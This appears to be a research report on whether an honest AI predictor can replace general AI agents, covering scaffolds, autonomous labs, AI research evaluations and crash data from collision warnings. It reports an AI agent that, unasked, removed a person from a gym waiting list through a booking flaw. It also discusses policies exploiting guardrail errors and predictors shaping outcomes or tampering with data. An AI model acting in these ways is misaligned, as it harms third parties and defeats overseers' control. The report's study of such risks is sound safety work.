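# Whether a Trustworthy Predictor Makes Building General AI Agents Unnecessary

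## Predictors, automatic controllers and general agents

An AI predictor takes a question and returns a probability or an explanation, and takes no other action. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. The leading AI companies are building agents for more and more kinds of work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it avoids behaviour its makers don't want. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the group, proposes putting the effort into a very good predictor instead. People would ask it about the likely results of different actions, then act themselves. Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about which needs would still require AI agents that act on their own, and whether people acting on a predictor's advice could meet the rest indefinitely.

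A navigation app finds the quickest route and leaves the driver to follow or ignore it, while a self-driving car finds the route and also steers. The example comes from Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky pictured an advanced AI that would work like Google Maps, reporting the consequences of possible actions and leaving the choice to the user. He wrote that hooking a car up to the map was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Engineers have since built self-driving cars, and passengers pay to ride in them. The essayist Gwern Branwen explains their appeal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, writing that "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving".

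### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine how much it can affect the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one category double weight.

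On this account, a predictor can have any level of intelligence, but it has no goal and can affect the world only through the answers it returns. The most detailed design of this kind is Scientist AI, which Bengio's group proposed and the nonprofit LawZero is developing.

A narrow controller is an automatic system that acts without a person, but only within one fixed task and a small set of actions. Such systems are common and seldom noticed. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, his response to Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, lists several: cars change the fuel mix and apply stability control without the driver's approval, computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, and factory robots move without a worker approving each motion. Bengio and colleagues also class self-driving cars as narrow controllers. A self-driving car has a goal and can do a good deal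 of damage, but its competence and actions are limited to driving.

A general agent pursues goals by choosing its own actions across most kinds of task, so it ranks high on all three components. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI must combine all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would remove most of that risk. A predictor lacks goals and has almost no affordances. A narrow controller has a goal but lacks breadth, which leaves some danger because, for instance, several narrow systems might collude. The boundary between narrow controllers and general agents is also unclear. A self-driving car that began to book its own repairs and negotiate with the insurer would be becoming more like a general agent. A useful check is whether an engineer could still list the system's possible actions in advance.

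The car and the map therefore illustrate less than they seem to, because they contrast a predictor with a narrow controller, and neither is a general agent.

### From predictor to agent

Karnofsky wrote out his predictor as a two-line program that computes a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable, because anyone could connect it to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor to find which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends them.

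Let *G* be the goal, *h* the history so far, and *A* the set of available actions.

1. For each action *a* in *A*, ask the predictor for P(*G* | *h*, do *a*), the probability of reaching the goal given the history and that action.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the action and its observed result to *h*.
4. Return to the first step until the goal is reached or time runs out.

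*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes an agent as having a world model, which assigns probabilities to what may happen, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history. The predictor supplies the world model, and the second step of the loop is the policy.

Suppose a car has to reach the station by nine, and the loop can choose among three actions. The numbers are invented.

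| Action | Probability of arriving by nine | Probability of injuring someone |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the motorway | 0.55 | 0.0001 |
| Take the bridge | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| Drive on the hard shoulder | 0.90 | 0.02 |

As written, the loop chooses the hard shoulder, because the goal mentions only nine o'clock. Something similar has happened with a real agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user had not told it to remove anyone, and the agent could not undo the change.

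The usual remedy is a guardrail, a check that blocks a proposed action when the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.001, the guardrail rules out the hard shoulder and the car takes the bridge. If the car then meets a queue on the approach, the program adds the queue to the history and queries the predictor again. The predictor now gives 0.30 for waiting, 0.46 for turning back to the motorway and 0.15 for parking and walking the rest of the way, so the car turns back.

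The first answer already took that second round into account. Suppose the predictor had put the chance of a queue at 0.25 and the chance of arriving if the bridge was clear at 0.78. The overall chance of arriving would then be 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.70. For a car that would stay in the queue, it would be 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.66. The prediction for one action therefore depends on what the system will do afterwards, so the predictor needs either information or an assumption about whether it will be consulted again.

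The predictor is the same throughout. Everything that makes the car an agent is in the scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable program code that calls the predictor repeatedly and uses its answers. Lu and Bengio recommend this structure for cases where people want an agent. In their example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and another layer of code compares those estimates with fixed limits before the patch can be installed.

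In his reply, Yudkowsky fairly objects to calling the step trivial. Google Maps does not examine every possible route, and for open-ended problems nobody can list all the options, so finding good candidates is a large part of the work. A programmer can ask a strong predictor for the candidates too, but could not rely on a weak one for them. Bengio and colleagues describe a system in which external code asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve the goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the resulting observations back to the predictor.

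The scaffold can be a person rather than code. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written at length on question-answering AI, observes that people who consult a tool often and always follow its advice have indirectly made it an agent. A driver who turns the wheel whenever the app displays an arrow is acting as a slow actuator for the app. Armstrong also argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a clever tool could find is to be turned into an agent with that goal, since the tool is its owner's most capable resource. An honest predictor would not aim to bring this about. But if asked for the odds of arriving by nine, it might correctly give a higher figure for a car under its control than for one driven by a person.

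So anyone who holds a good enough predictor can build an agent from it, and the open issue is whether anyone needs to.

### Three ways of meeting a need

A person can act on the predictor's advice, which this report calls human execution. Alternatively, a narrow controller can act, perhaps one that engineers designed with the predictor's help, or a general agent can. The test for any particular need is whether human execution suffices, then whether a narrow controller does, and in either case for how long. A need that neither can meet is a residual need, and only residual needs could make it necessary to build general agents.

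Driving illustrates the test. Human execution is enough for choosing a route but not for catching a skid, because the car would spin before the driver could read any advice. The limit here is the delay, the time from an event to the first corrective action that responds to it. Stability control, a narrow controller, handles the skid. A passenger who cannot drive needs a self-driving car, which is a larger controller but still a narrow one. If the road is closed and the hotel at the far end has given away the room, a person with a telephone and a good predictor can find another route and another room. Driving therefore leaves no residual need for a general agent.

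An arrangement in which a predictor advises and people act can work at first and later stop working. A driver can weigh the advice for one car, but a dispatcher with a thousand cars will approve whatever appears on the screen, and is then only nominally in control.

### What "unnecessary" can mean

People who say that a predictor makes agents unnecessary may be making quite different claims.

They may mean that every need can be met without general agents. Bengio and colleagues come close to claiming this for science, arguing that a predictor can propose experiments for people to run and that nobody has to train an agent to make discoveries. For AI as a whole, they claim only that society could have "many of the benefits" without the extreme risks.

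They may instead concede that some needs go unmet and hold that meeting them is not worth the danger. This judgement about risk could be right even if there were many such needs. Bengio and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, the rule against running an experiment that may cause extreme harm when the likelihood of that harm is unknown. But in the same paper they accept that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend people against a hostile one, which is the most serious difficulty for this view. If so, going without agents also carries a catastrophic risk, and precaution gives reasons both for and against building them.

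Or they may mean only that people could manage without agents for now. Branwen argues against this claim in his essay, calling reliance on advisory AI a "highly unstable equilibrium" because those who use agents will outcompete those who do not. But he could be right even if no need goes unmet. A company might do everything it has to do by human execution and still lose its customers to a faster rival. A switch to agents because they are cheaper is therefore poor evidence of an unmet need, but good evidence that the arrangement without agents is breaking down.

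### What a trustworthy predictor settles, and what it leaves open

Here, a predictor is trustworthy if it is honest and disinterested. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70 in 100 of the events to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent occur. It is disinterested if it was not trained or selected for the effects its answers have on the world.

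Assuming that the predictor is trustworthy rules out hidden goals, and therefore manipulation, by definition. This is a large assumption because a system rewarded for long-run accuracy, for example, would have an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer its users towards easy questions.

Granting it also removes a subtler problem, the self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a widely read predictor gives a bank a 5 per cent chance of failing this month. Depositors stay calm, and 5 per cent of such banks fail. If it had published 99 per cent, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money, and 99 per cent would have failed. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The usual logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by how unlikely it made the actual outcome, gives an average penalty of about 0.199 for the 5 per cent forecast and 0.056 for the 99 per cent one, because the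 outcome is more certain in the second case. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) identifies this freedom to choose between calibrated answers as a flaw in predictors scored against real outcomes, and proposes that the system return a set of answers instead. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. That blocks the influence, but a forecast made on that assumption is not much help if a million drivers are about to read that the bridge is clear. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among the self-consistent answers by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Whoever writes those rules is choosing an outcome, so the rules still contain a goal, but people can inspect it.

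A trustworthy predictor could still be misused. Karnofsky accepted in 2011 that his reporting program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to seize power than about a runaway machine. The 2026 safety argument does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm, or agents that others build on top of one.

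People may also ignore good advice or be unable to judge it. In Yudkowsky's example, a predictor names a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, but humans may be unable to verify its explanation of why the protein works. A doctor then has to take the answer on faith or not use it, and the predictor's honesty does not make that choice easier.

A trustworthy predictor also does not settle what should happen when the guardrail blocks an action. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds one, and Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option. Abstaining can itself be risky, as when a car is skidding, and they note that such situations need a separate analysis.

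Finally, an honest predictor can be uninformative. If 60 per cent of all journeys to the station arrive on time, a predictor that always answers 0.6 is calibrated but does not help the driver choose a road. Bengio and colleagues say their argument does not cover harms from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. More computing power brings a predictor closer to the best conclusion its data allow, but if the data are missing, someone has to collect them.

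## Scientific research: Scientist AI and experiments run by people

When Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, they argued that an AI that takes no actions would not soon reach its limit in scientific research. They wrote that a system does not need human-like agency to come up with hypotheses and design good experiments to test them. Someone still has to carry out those experiments, because a predictor that lacks data can only report how uncertain it is, and in science the missing data usually come from experiments.

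### How a predictor can choose experiments

Scientist AI combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives more weight to those that fit the data better and have shorter descriptions. The inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. In each research cycle, the system proposes an experiment for which the leading theories predict different results, people run or simulate it, and the system adds the result to its data and updates the weights.

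To rank the candidates, the system uses information gain, which measures how far an experiment should reduce, on average, the uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose a chemist has two equally likely explanations for a failed reaction, damp solvent (theory A) and a contaminated catalyst (theory B). Let *T* be the true theory and *Y* the result of a test. Then

I(*T*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *T*)

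H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the result before the test, and H(*Y* | *T*) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true theory. For a yes-or-no result with probability *p*, H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain result.

A sensitive test for moisture comes out positive with probability 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. The chemist considers the theories equally likely and so expects a positive result half the time, which makes H(*Y*) 1 bit. If the chemist knew which theory was true, the uncertainty about the result would be 0.47 bits. The test therefore yields, on average, about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true.

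| Test | Chance of a positive result under A | Chance of a positive result under B | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive moisture test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Crude moisture test | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
| Broken instrument | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

All three results are equally hard to guess in advance, but the chemist learns much only from the first. One positive result from the sensitive test raises the probability of theory A from 50 to 90 per cent. To reach similar confidence with the crude test, the chemist would have to repeat it until one kind of result led the other by six, which takes about 25 runs on average.

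Twenty-five runs may still be the better choice if the crude test takes an hour and the sensitive one takes a month. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets out a rule for automated laboratories that takes such differences into account. The laboratory scores each experiment by adding the expected usefulness of the result to the information gain and subtracting the cost and risk, then picks the experiment with the highest score. Every term except usefulness has a weight, so whoever sets the weights decides how much money and danger a discovery is worth.

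Chemists could never list all possible experiments, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a second neural network to suggest them, with more informative experiments suggested more often. To create each training example, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory would produce. It scores the result by how much more likely it is under that theory than overall. If theory A is true, a positive result on the sensitive test scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, and a negative one scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. With nine positives for every negative, the average is the same 0.53 bits. The calculation runs inside the predictor's own model, and no lab work takes place until it has finished.

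By the paper's own definition, this second network has a goal, because it prefers informative experiments to uninformative ones. Bengio and colleagues say their method removes the need for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. This is a narrower claim than saying research needs no agents. They also recognize that a system could satisfy a preference for information by tampering with the source of the data. They would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and have a guardrail screen the rest for harm. The remaining protection is that the network's output is only a proposal, which a person can turn down.

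### Learning causes without acting

An old objection holds that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. Rob Wiblin put a version of it to Bengio in an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. Wiblin suggested that predictors might always be less intelligent than agents because they can't run experiments to find out how things work.

The objection's central point is sound. Suppose hospital records show that 90 per cent of patients who take a drug recover and only 10 per cent of the others do. One theory is that the drug works. Another is that it does nothing, and the half of patients with mild cases are the ones who take it. Both theories predict the same records, so a million more would not help decide between them. But if a doctor gives the drug to a patient picked at random, the first theory predicts recovery with probability 0.9 and the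 second with probability 0.5. If the theories start out equally likely, that one case yields on average about 0.15 bits of information about which is right.

Bengio replies that making the best prediction from the available information is a separate problem from working out which actions would bring in better information. A good predictor can do both, because it can also predict information gain. A learner needs data from interventions, but it doesn't have to carry them out itself. The experiment's advantage over existing records comes from the doctor's intervention, and the calculation is the same whether a doctor, a robot or the predictor gives the pill.

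The reply does depend on honest records of who did what and why. If technicians skip the fiddly experiments without recording it, or doctors give the trial drug to the patients they feel hopeful about, the hidden selection that spoiled the hospital records returns. A laboratory that has people run its experiments therefore has to log the proposals they refuse as well as those they carry out, and should randomize these choices wherever it can. Good clinical trials already require this discipline.

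Wiblin also raised the issue of practical skill, saying that a year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but still struggled to use a web page. Bengio answered that a predictor does not need experience of its own, because it can learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cites a 2025 study in which models that answered scientific questions well did not reliably perform well at laboratory work. This is a serious problem for an AI that runs a laboratory alone, but it matters less for an adviser, because the person at the bench supplies the skill.

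### From a guardrail to an agent

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues accepted narrow agents, such as a system that operates the robots in a drug discovery laboratory. Its developers would train it only on its speciality and restrict its actions to the apparatus, and the predictor would check what it proposed to do. Bengio and colleagues also wanted the predictor to help find out whether anyone could safely build the superintelligent agent that defence might require. For science, then, they originally proposed that people choose the experiments, that people or narrow machines carry them out, and that general agents not be used.

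By April 2026 Bengio had changed his emphasis. He told 80,000 Hours that the way he had presented the idea "could have been better", because he had focused on predictors without goals while the world was demanding and building agents. He said the next step after the guardrail was an agentic Scientist AI, which would turn the honest predictor's answers into a policy, as in the loop for the car that had to reach the station.

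This design is vulnerable because a capable policy can learn to exploit its guardrail's mistakes, much as users find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. Bengio proposes training one network to do both jobs and preventing the policy from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. He expected the full agent to need about as much computing power as the leading commercial models. His nonprofit, LawZero, had raised about 35 million dollars from philanthropy, so a company or a government would have to pay for most of it.

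In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", into the scaffold. Their safety proof does not cover the resulting agents or multiple interacting predictors.

Under one rule in that paper, the results of acting on a prediction never feed back into the training run that produced the predictor. They may go into a larger dataset used to train the next predictor in a later run. The rule keeps the predictor disinterested, but it slows the cycle of laboratory research. Bengio said in April that a user could also include new results in the question, though the system would need further training to retain them permanently.

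Bengio concedes little here to the view that research needs agents. The reason he gave for the change was demand, and he named no scientific problem that a predictor and a team of people could not handle. The remark about creative thought comes closest, since it suggests that a system that only answers questions does not go looking for ideas. This recalls Yudkowsky's point that finding good candidates is a large part of the work. But a program could ask the predictor for ideas a thousand times and print the best ten without doing anything outside the computer. Bengio concedes more on safety. He hopes to prove the same guarantees for an agent, and until he does, a laboratory that uses one takes on a risk that the 2025 arrangement avoids.

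### Laboratories that run their own experiments

Companies and universities have built laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. In the largest recent trial, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, an automated facility that customers run remotely through software. The task was to find a cheaper mixture for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins from the contents of cells without keeping the cells alive.

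GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Once the model had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds to beat the previous record. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40 per cent, to 422 dollars per gram according to R&D World, a trade publication. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the scientific report on the experiment, states that each litre of mixture also yielded 27 per cent more protein.

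R&D World describes six months of work with "minimal human intervention". People had chosen the process to improve and the measure of success, built the laboratory and connected the model to it. The system then designed and ran the experiments, analyzed the results and formed the next hypothesis.

The experiment is impressive, but it is weak evidence that research needs an autonomous agent. Six rounds in six months is an average of one decision a month, each covering about 6,000 mixtures. A biologist could have read, questioned and approved every plan without noticeable delay. People could not easily have pipetted some 200 mixtures a day for half a year, but a robot that dispenses liquids is a narrow controller. The remaining task, designing the mixtures, is advice. Only the browser goes further, since Bengio and colleagues warn that internet access greatly widens what an AI can affect, but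 a person could have downloaded the papers.

*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a report from a Chinese science newspaper, describes an automated laboratory at Google where people remain more closely involved. The AI designs molecules, plans the experiments, reads the results and revises the next plan. Software tracks the position of the robot arm and the contents of each well in a digital copy of the workbench, and checks every instruction for collisions and mismatched containers before the robot receives it. Researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

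In one case that shows why review matters, the system wrongly concluded that it had found molecules that bind better to myoglobin, a muscle protein. A control, a comparison run without the effect being tested, showed that the molecules did not recognise myoglobin at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round improved. Running a control is standard laboratory practice, which an honest predictor could have recommended and a technician could have carried out.

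In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had a chemistry agent work within limits that people had set in advance. It submitted measurements, interpreted the readings, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants. The researchers then had it choose which samples to measure next, using archived results in place of the instrument. It reached the best sample at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The reduction came entirely from its choice of samples, so a technician who measured them in the same order would have needed no more measurements than the agent did.

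Many automated laboratories use no general AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists the usual methods for choosing experiments, including Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and picks the most promising next trial. These methods are narrow controllers. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one such laboratory, where a machine tests 30 catalysts in two hours, and credits the main advance to the human expertise built into the learning process.

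A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has gone further by letting its system choose the research questions. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes how the system picks biological questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. It comes nearest to a machine that does research by itself, though on one well-studied organism. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes from the older cases that AI can complete parts of the research cycle within a limited apparatus, and that nobody has yet shown a general scientist that works unattended. People also have to fix the robots, as the headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, indicates.

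### Separating the choice from the work

In these laboratories the same system usually chooses the experiments and controls the equipment, so it is hard to tell how much combining the two jobs contributes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated them in AI research. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, described experiments in words and drew conclusions from the results, but could not write or run experiment code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of processor time.

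Twenty-four human experts, recruited from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, took the Researcher's role under the same rules. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard for judging models. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost 282 dollars, compared with 9,123 dollars for an expert. So a model that only proposes experiments can already choose them better than good human researchers, at least on problems with quick and clean feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

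A smaller comparison in the same study tests Bengio's claim more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and run them. It scored 0.80, against 0.84 when it had to work through the separate coder, so there is no evidence that acting for itself gave the model a better feel for the problem. But the confidence interval is wide enough that separating the jobs could still lower the score by nearly a third, so the test rules out only a large effect. The combined agent cost about half as much to run and carried out about three times as many training runs, but it was slightly more prone to chase random variation in the scores.

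TasteVal still did not test human execution, because its experts chose experiments and a machine ran them. In Bengio's arrangement, the machine chooses and people run the experiments. The Researcher was also an agent rather than only a predictor, since it had a score to maximise and could cancel an experiment halfway, though it acted only by making requests.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured prediction on its own. They showed models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 because of random variation. Models have closed about half the gap between those two figures. A better predictor saves the most work in this part of research, because nobody has to run an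 experiment whose result is already clear.

Biology looks harder. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the archives of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the records that existed at the time, and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice loses marks. Still, a one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to use by themselves, which favours keeping a biologist in the conversation.

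People also seem to be better than models at choosing which problems to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

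These gaps may close soon, given how fast the scores are rising. That would strengthen the case for a predictor but not for an autonomous agent, because a system with excellent judgement about questions can give its ranking to a person as easily as to a robot.

### A limit or a cost

What a predictor learns from an experiment depends on what someone did and what happened, not on when they did it. Slow execution by people therefore delays knowledge but doesn't prevent the predictor from gaining any of it. The delay can still do harm, as when a vaccine arrives a month late in an epidemic.

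A laboratory can often make up for delays by running more experiments at once. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. Testing one dose at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten tests in ten rounds. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses at once narrows the range to 32 doses, and a second batch of 31 finds the answer. That takes 62 tests but only two rounds, so if each round has to wait a week for a person, the answer comes in two weeks instead of ten.

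The exchange has limits. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more machines only allow more experiments per round. Finishing the dose search in a single round would take 1,023 tests. When samples are scarce or tests are dangerous, as with rare tissue or trials on patients, large batches may be ruled out, and the number of rounds then determines how long the work takes. The hour a person spends reading the plan adds little to a laboratory experiment whose cells take days to grow, but it can take up most of the schedule when software experiments finish in minutes.

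A few experiments need a faster response than a person can give. A reaction that starts to overheat needs cooling within seconds, so laboratories fit a thermostat or a cut-off valve. These devices act automatically, like stability control in a skidding car, and don't have to evaluate the research.

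## Collision avoidance: warning the human or acting automatically

Cars and fighter aircraft allow a comparison between warning a person and acting automatically. Some have systems that detect a coming collision and warn the driver or pilot, while others have systems that detect it in much the same way and then brake or pull up automatically. Because both kinds use similar sensors, the difference in crashes is a fair measure of how much it matters whether a person or a machine acts on the prediction. Laboratories rarely have this comparison. A laboratory that fits a cut-off valve because nobody could shut down an overheating reaction in time rarely knows what an alarm alone would have achieved.

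### Warnings and automatic braking in cars

Forward collision warning sounds an alarm when a car is closing too quickly on the vehicle ahead and leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not react. Many cars also have an intermediate feature that adds force when the driver brakes too gently.

An early comparison came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014 to compare cars that had one of these optional systems with cars of the same model without it. Cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often per insured year, and cars with a warning and automatic braking 50 per cent less often. A Volvo system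 that braked at low speeds without warning the driver cut these crashes by 43 per cent, more than a warning alone did. The Volvo result is weaker evidence, though, because Volvo fitted the system to every car and Cicchino had to use other makers' cars for comparison.

Larger studies followed from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, covered 47 million vehicles and used crash data from 13 states. Warnings alone cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 16 per cent, and warnings with automatic braking cut them by 49 per cent.

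The newest large study, PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles and crashes in 16 states. It again found a 49 per cent reduction for automatic braking, with 46 per cent in the oldest cars and 52 per cent in the newest. It gives no figure for warnings alone, because too few recent cars have warnings without automatic braking. A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a 55 per cent reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

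| Study | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Reduction with warning alone | Reduction with warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | All | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino | With injuries | 20% | 56% |
| Aukema and colleagues | All | 16% | 49% |
| Aukema and colleagues | With injuries | 19% | 53% |
| PARTS, January 2025 | All | no comparison | 49% |
| PARTS, November 2025 | With moderate or worse injuries | no comparison | 55% |

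These PARTS studies did not measure how far each car had travelled, so they allowed for time on the road by counting how often each group of cars was hit from behind. A car's own brakes should hardly affect that number. In the January 2025 data, cars with automatic braking had struck the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and had been struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, a raw reduction of 58 per cent. Adjusting for drivers, roads and the lower crash rates of newer cars brought the reduction down to 49 per cent.

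One weakness of the method is that automatic braking may affect how often a car is hit from behind. Cicchino found that cars with warnings and automatic braking were hit from behind 20 per cent more often, presumably because they stop harder than the driver behind expects. If that held in the PARTS data, a true reduction of 39 per cent would look like 49 per cent, since 0.61/1.2 is 0.51. Cars with warnings alone were hit from behind 13 per cent less often, so a true reduction of 27 per cent would look like 16 per cent, which is exactly the gap between the two studies' figures.

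NHTSA's summary, *PARTS*, supports the higher figure for automatic braking. An independent calculation from recorded mileage gave a 50 per cent reduction, compared with 48 per cent by the usual method. Automatic braking therefore prevents about half of these crashes, while a warning alone prevents between a sixth and a quarter. Some of the difference may come from drivers who had switched the warning off, because the studies record only whether a car had a system, not whether it was on.

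Most of the rest probably comes from the driver's delay in reacting. Suppose a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour, or 25 metres a second, needs 39 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on, and the traffic 50 metres ahead has stopped. With a system that reacts in 0.2 seconds, the car travels 5 metres before braking and stops 6 metres short of the queue. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the alarm and press the pedal travels 37.5 metres before braking and hits the queue at about 74 kilometres an hour.

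Warning the driver sooner could produce many needless alarms. To leave 1.5 seconds for a reaction, the alarm would have to sound about 77 metres from the queue, where most drivers are about to brake anyway. If a trustworthy predictor correctly gave a 3 per cent chance of a crash at that point, 97 of every 100 alarms would be needless. At 44 metres the chance might be 95 per cent, because an attentive driver would have braked by then, but only the machine could still stop the car in time. An automatic system can wait for this more certain prediction because it reacts faster than a driver.

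Warnings do have practical advantages. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems*, a study of large trucks on US motorways, found both warnings and automatic braking effective. It also notes that some warning systems can be fitted to existing trucks, which brings the benefit sooner and at lower cost.

### Fighter aircraft and the ground

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter, according to Air Force Magazine. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of which way was up. Engineers tried six warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed collision avoidance research for the US Air Force, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour "hadn't changed even though all these systems had been added".

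Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give three reasons why warning the pilot can fail: an unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond, an alert pilot may misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and false alarms reduce trust. Burns said that pilots annoyed by early warnings ignored them or switched them off.

In 2014 the Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, known as Auto GCAS, which flies the aircraft away from the ground. Niedober et al. (2014) and Burns describe how it works:

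1. Satellite and inertial navigation place the aircraft on a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off.
2. The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with the highest ground ahead.
3. As the margin shrinks, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display.
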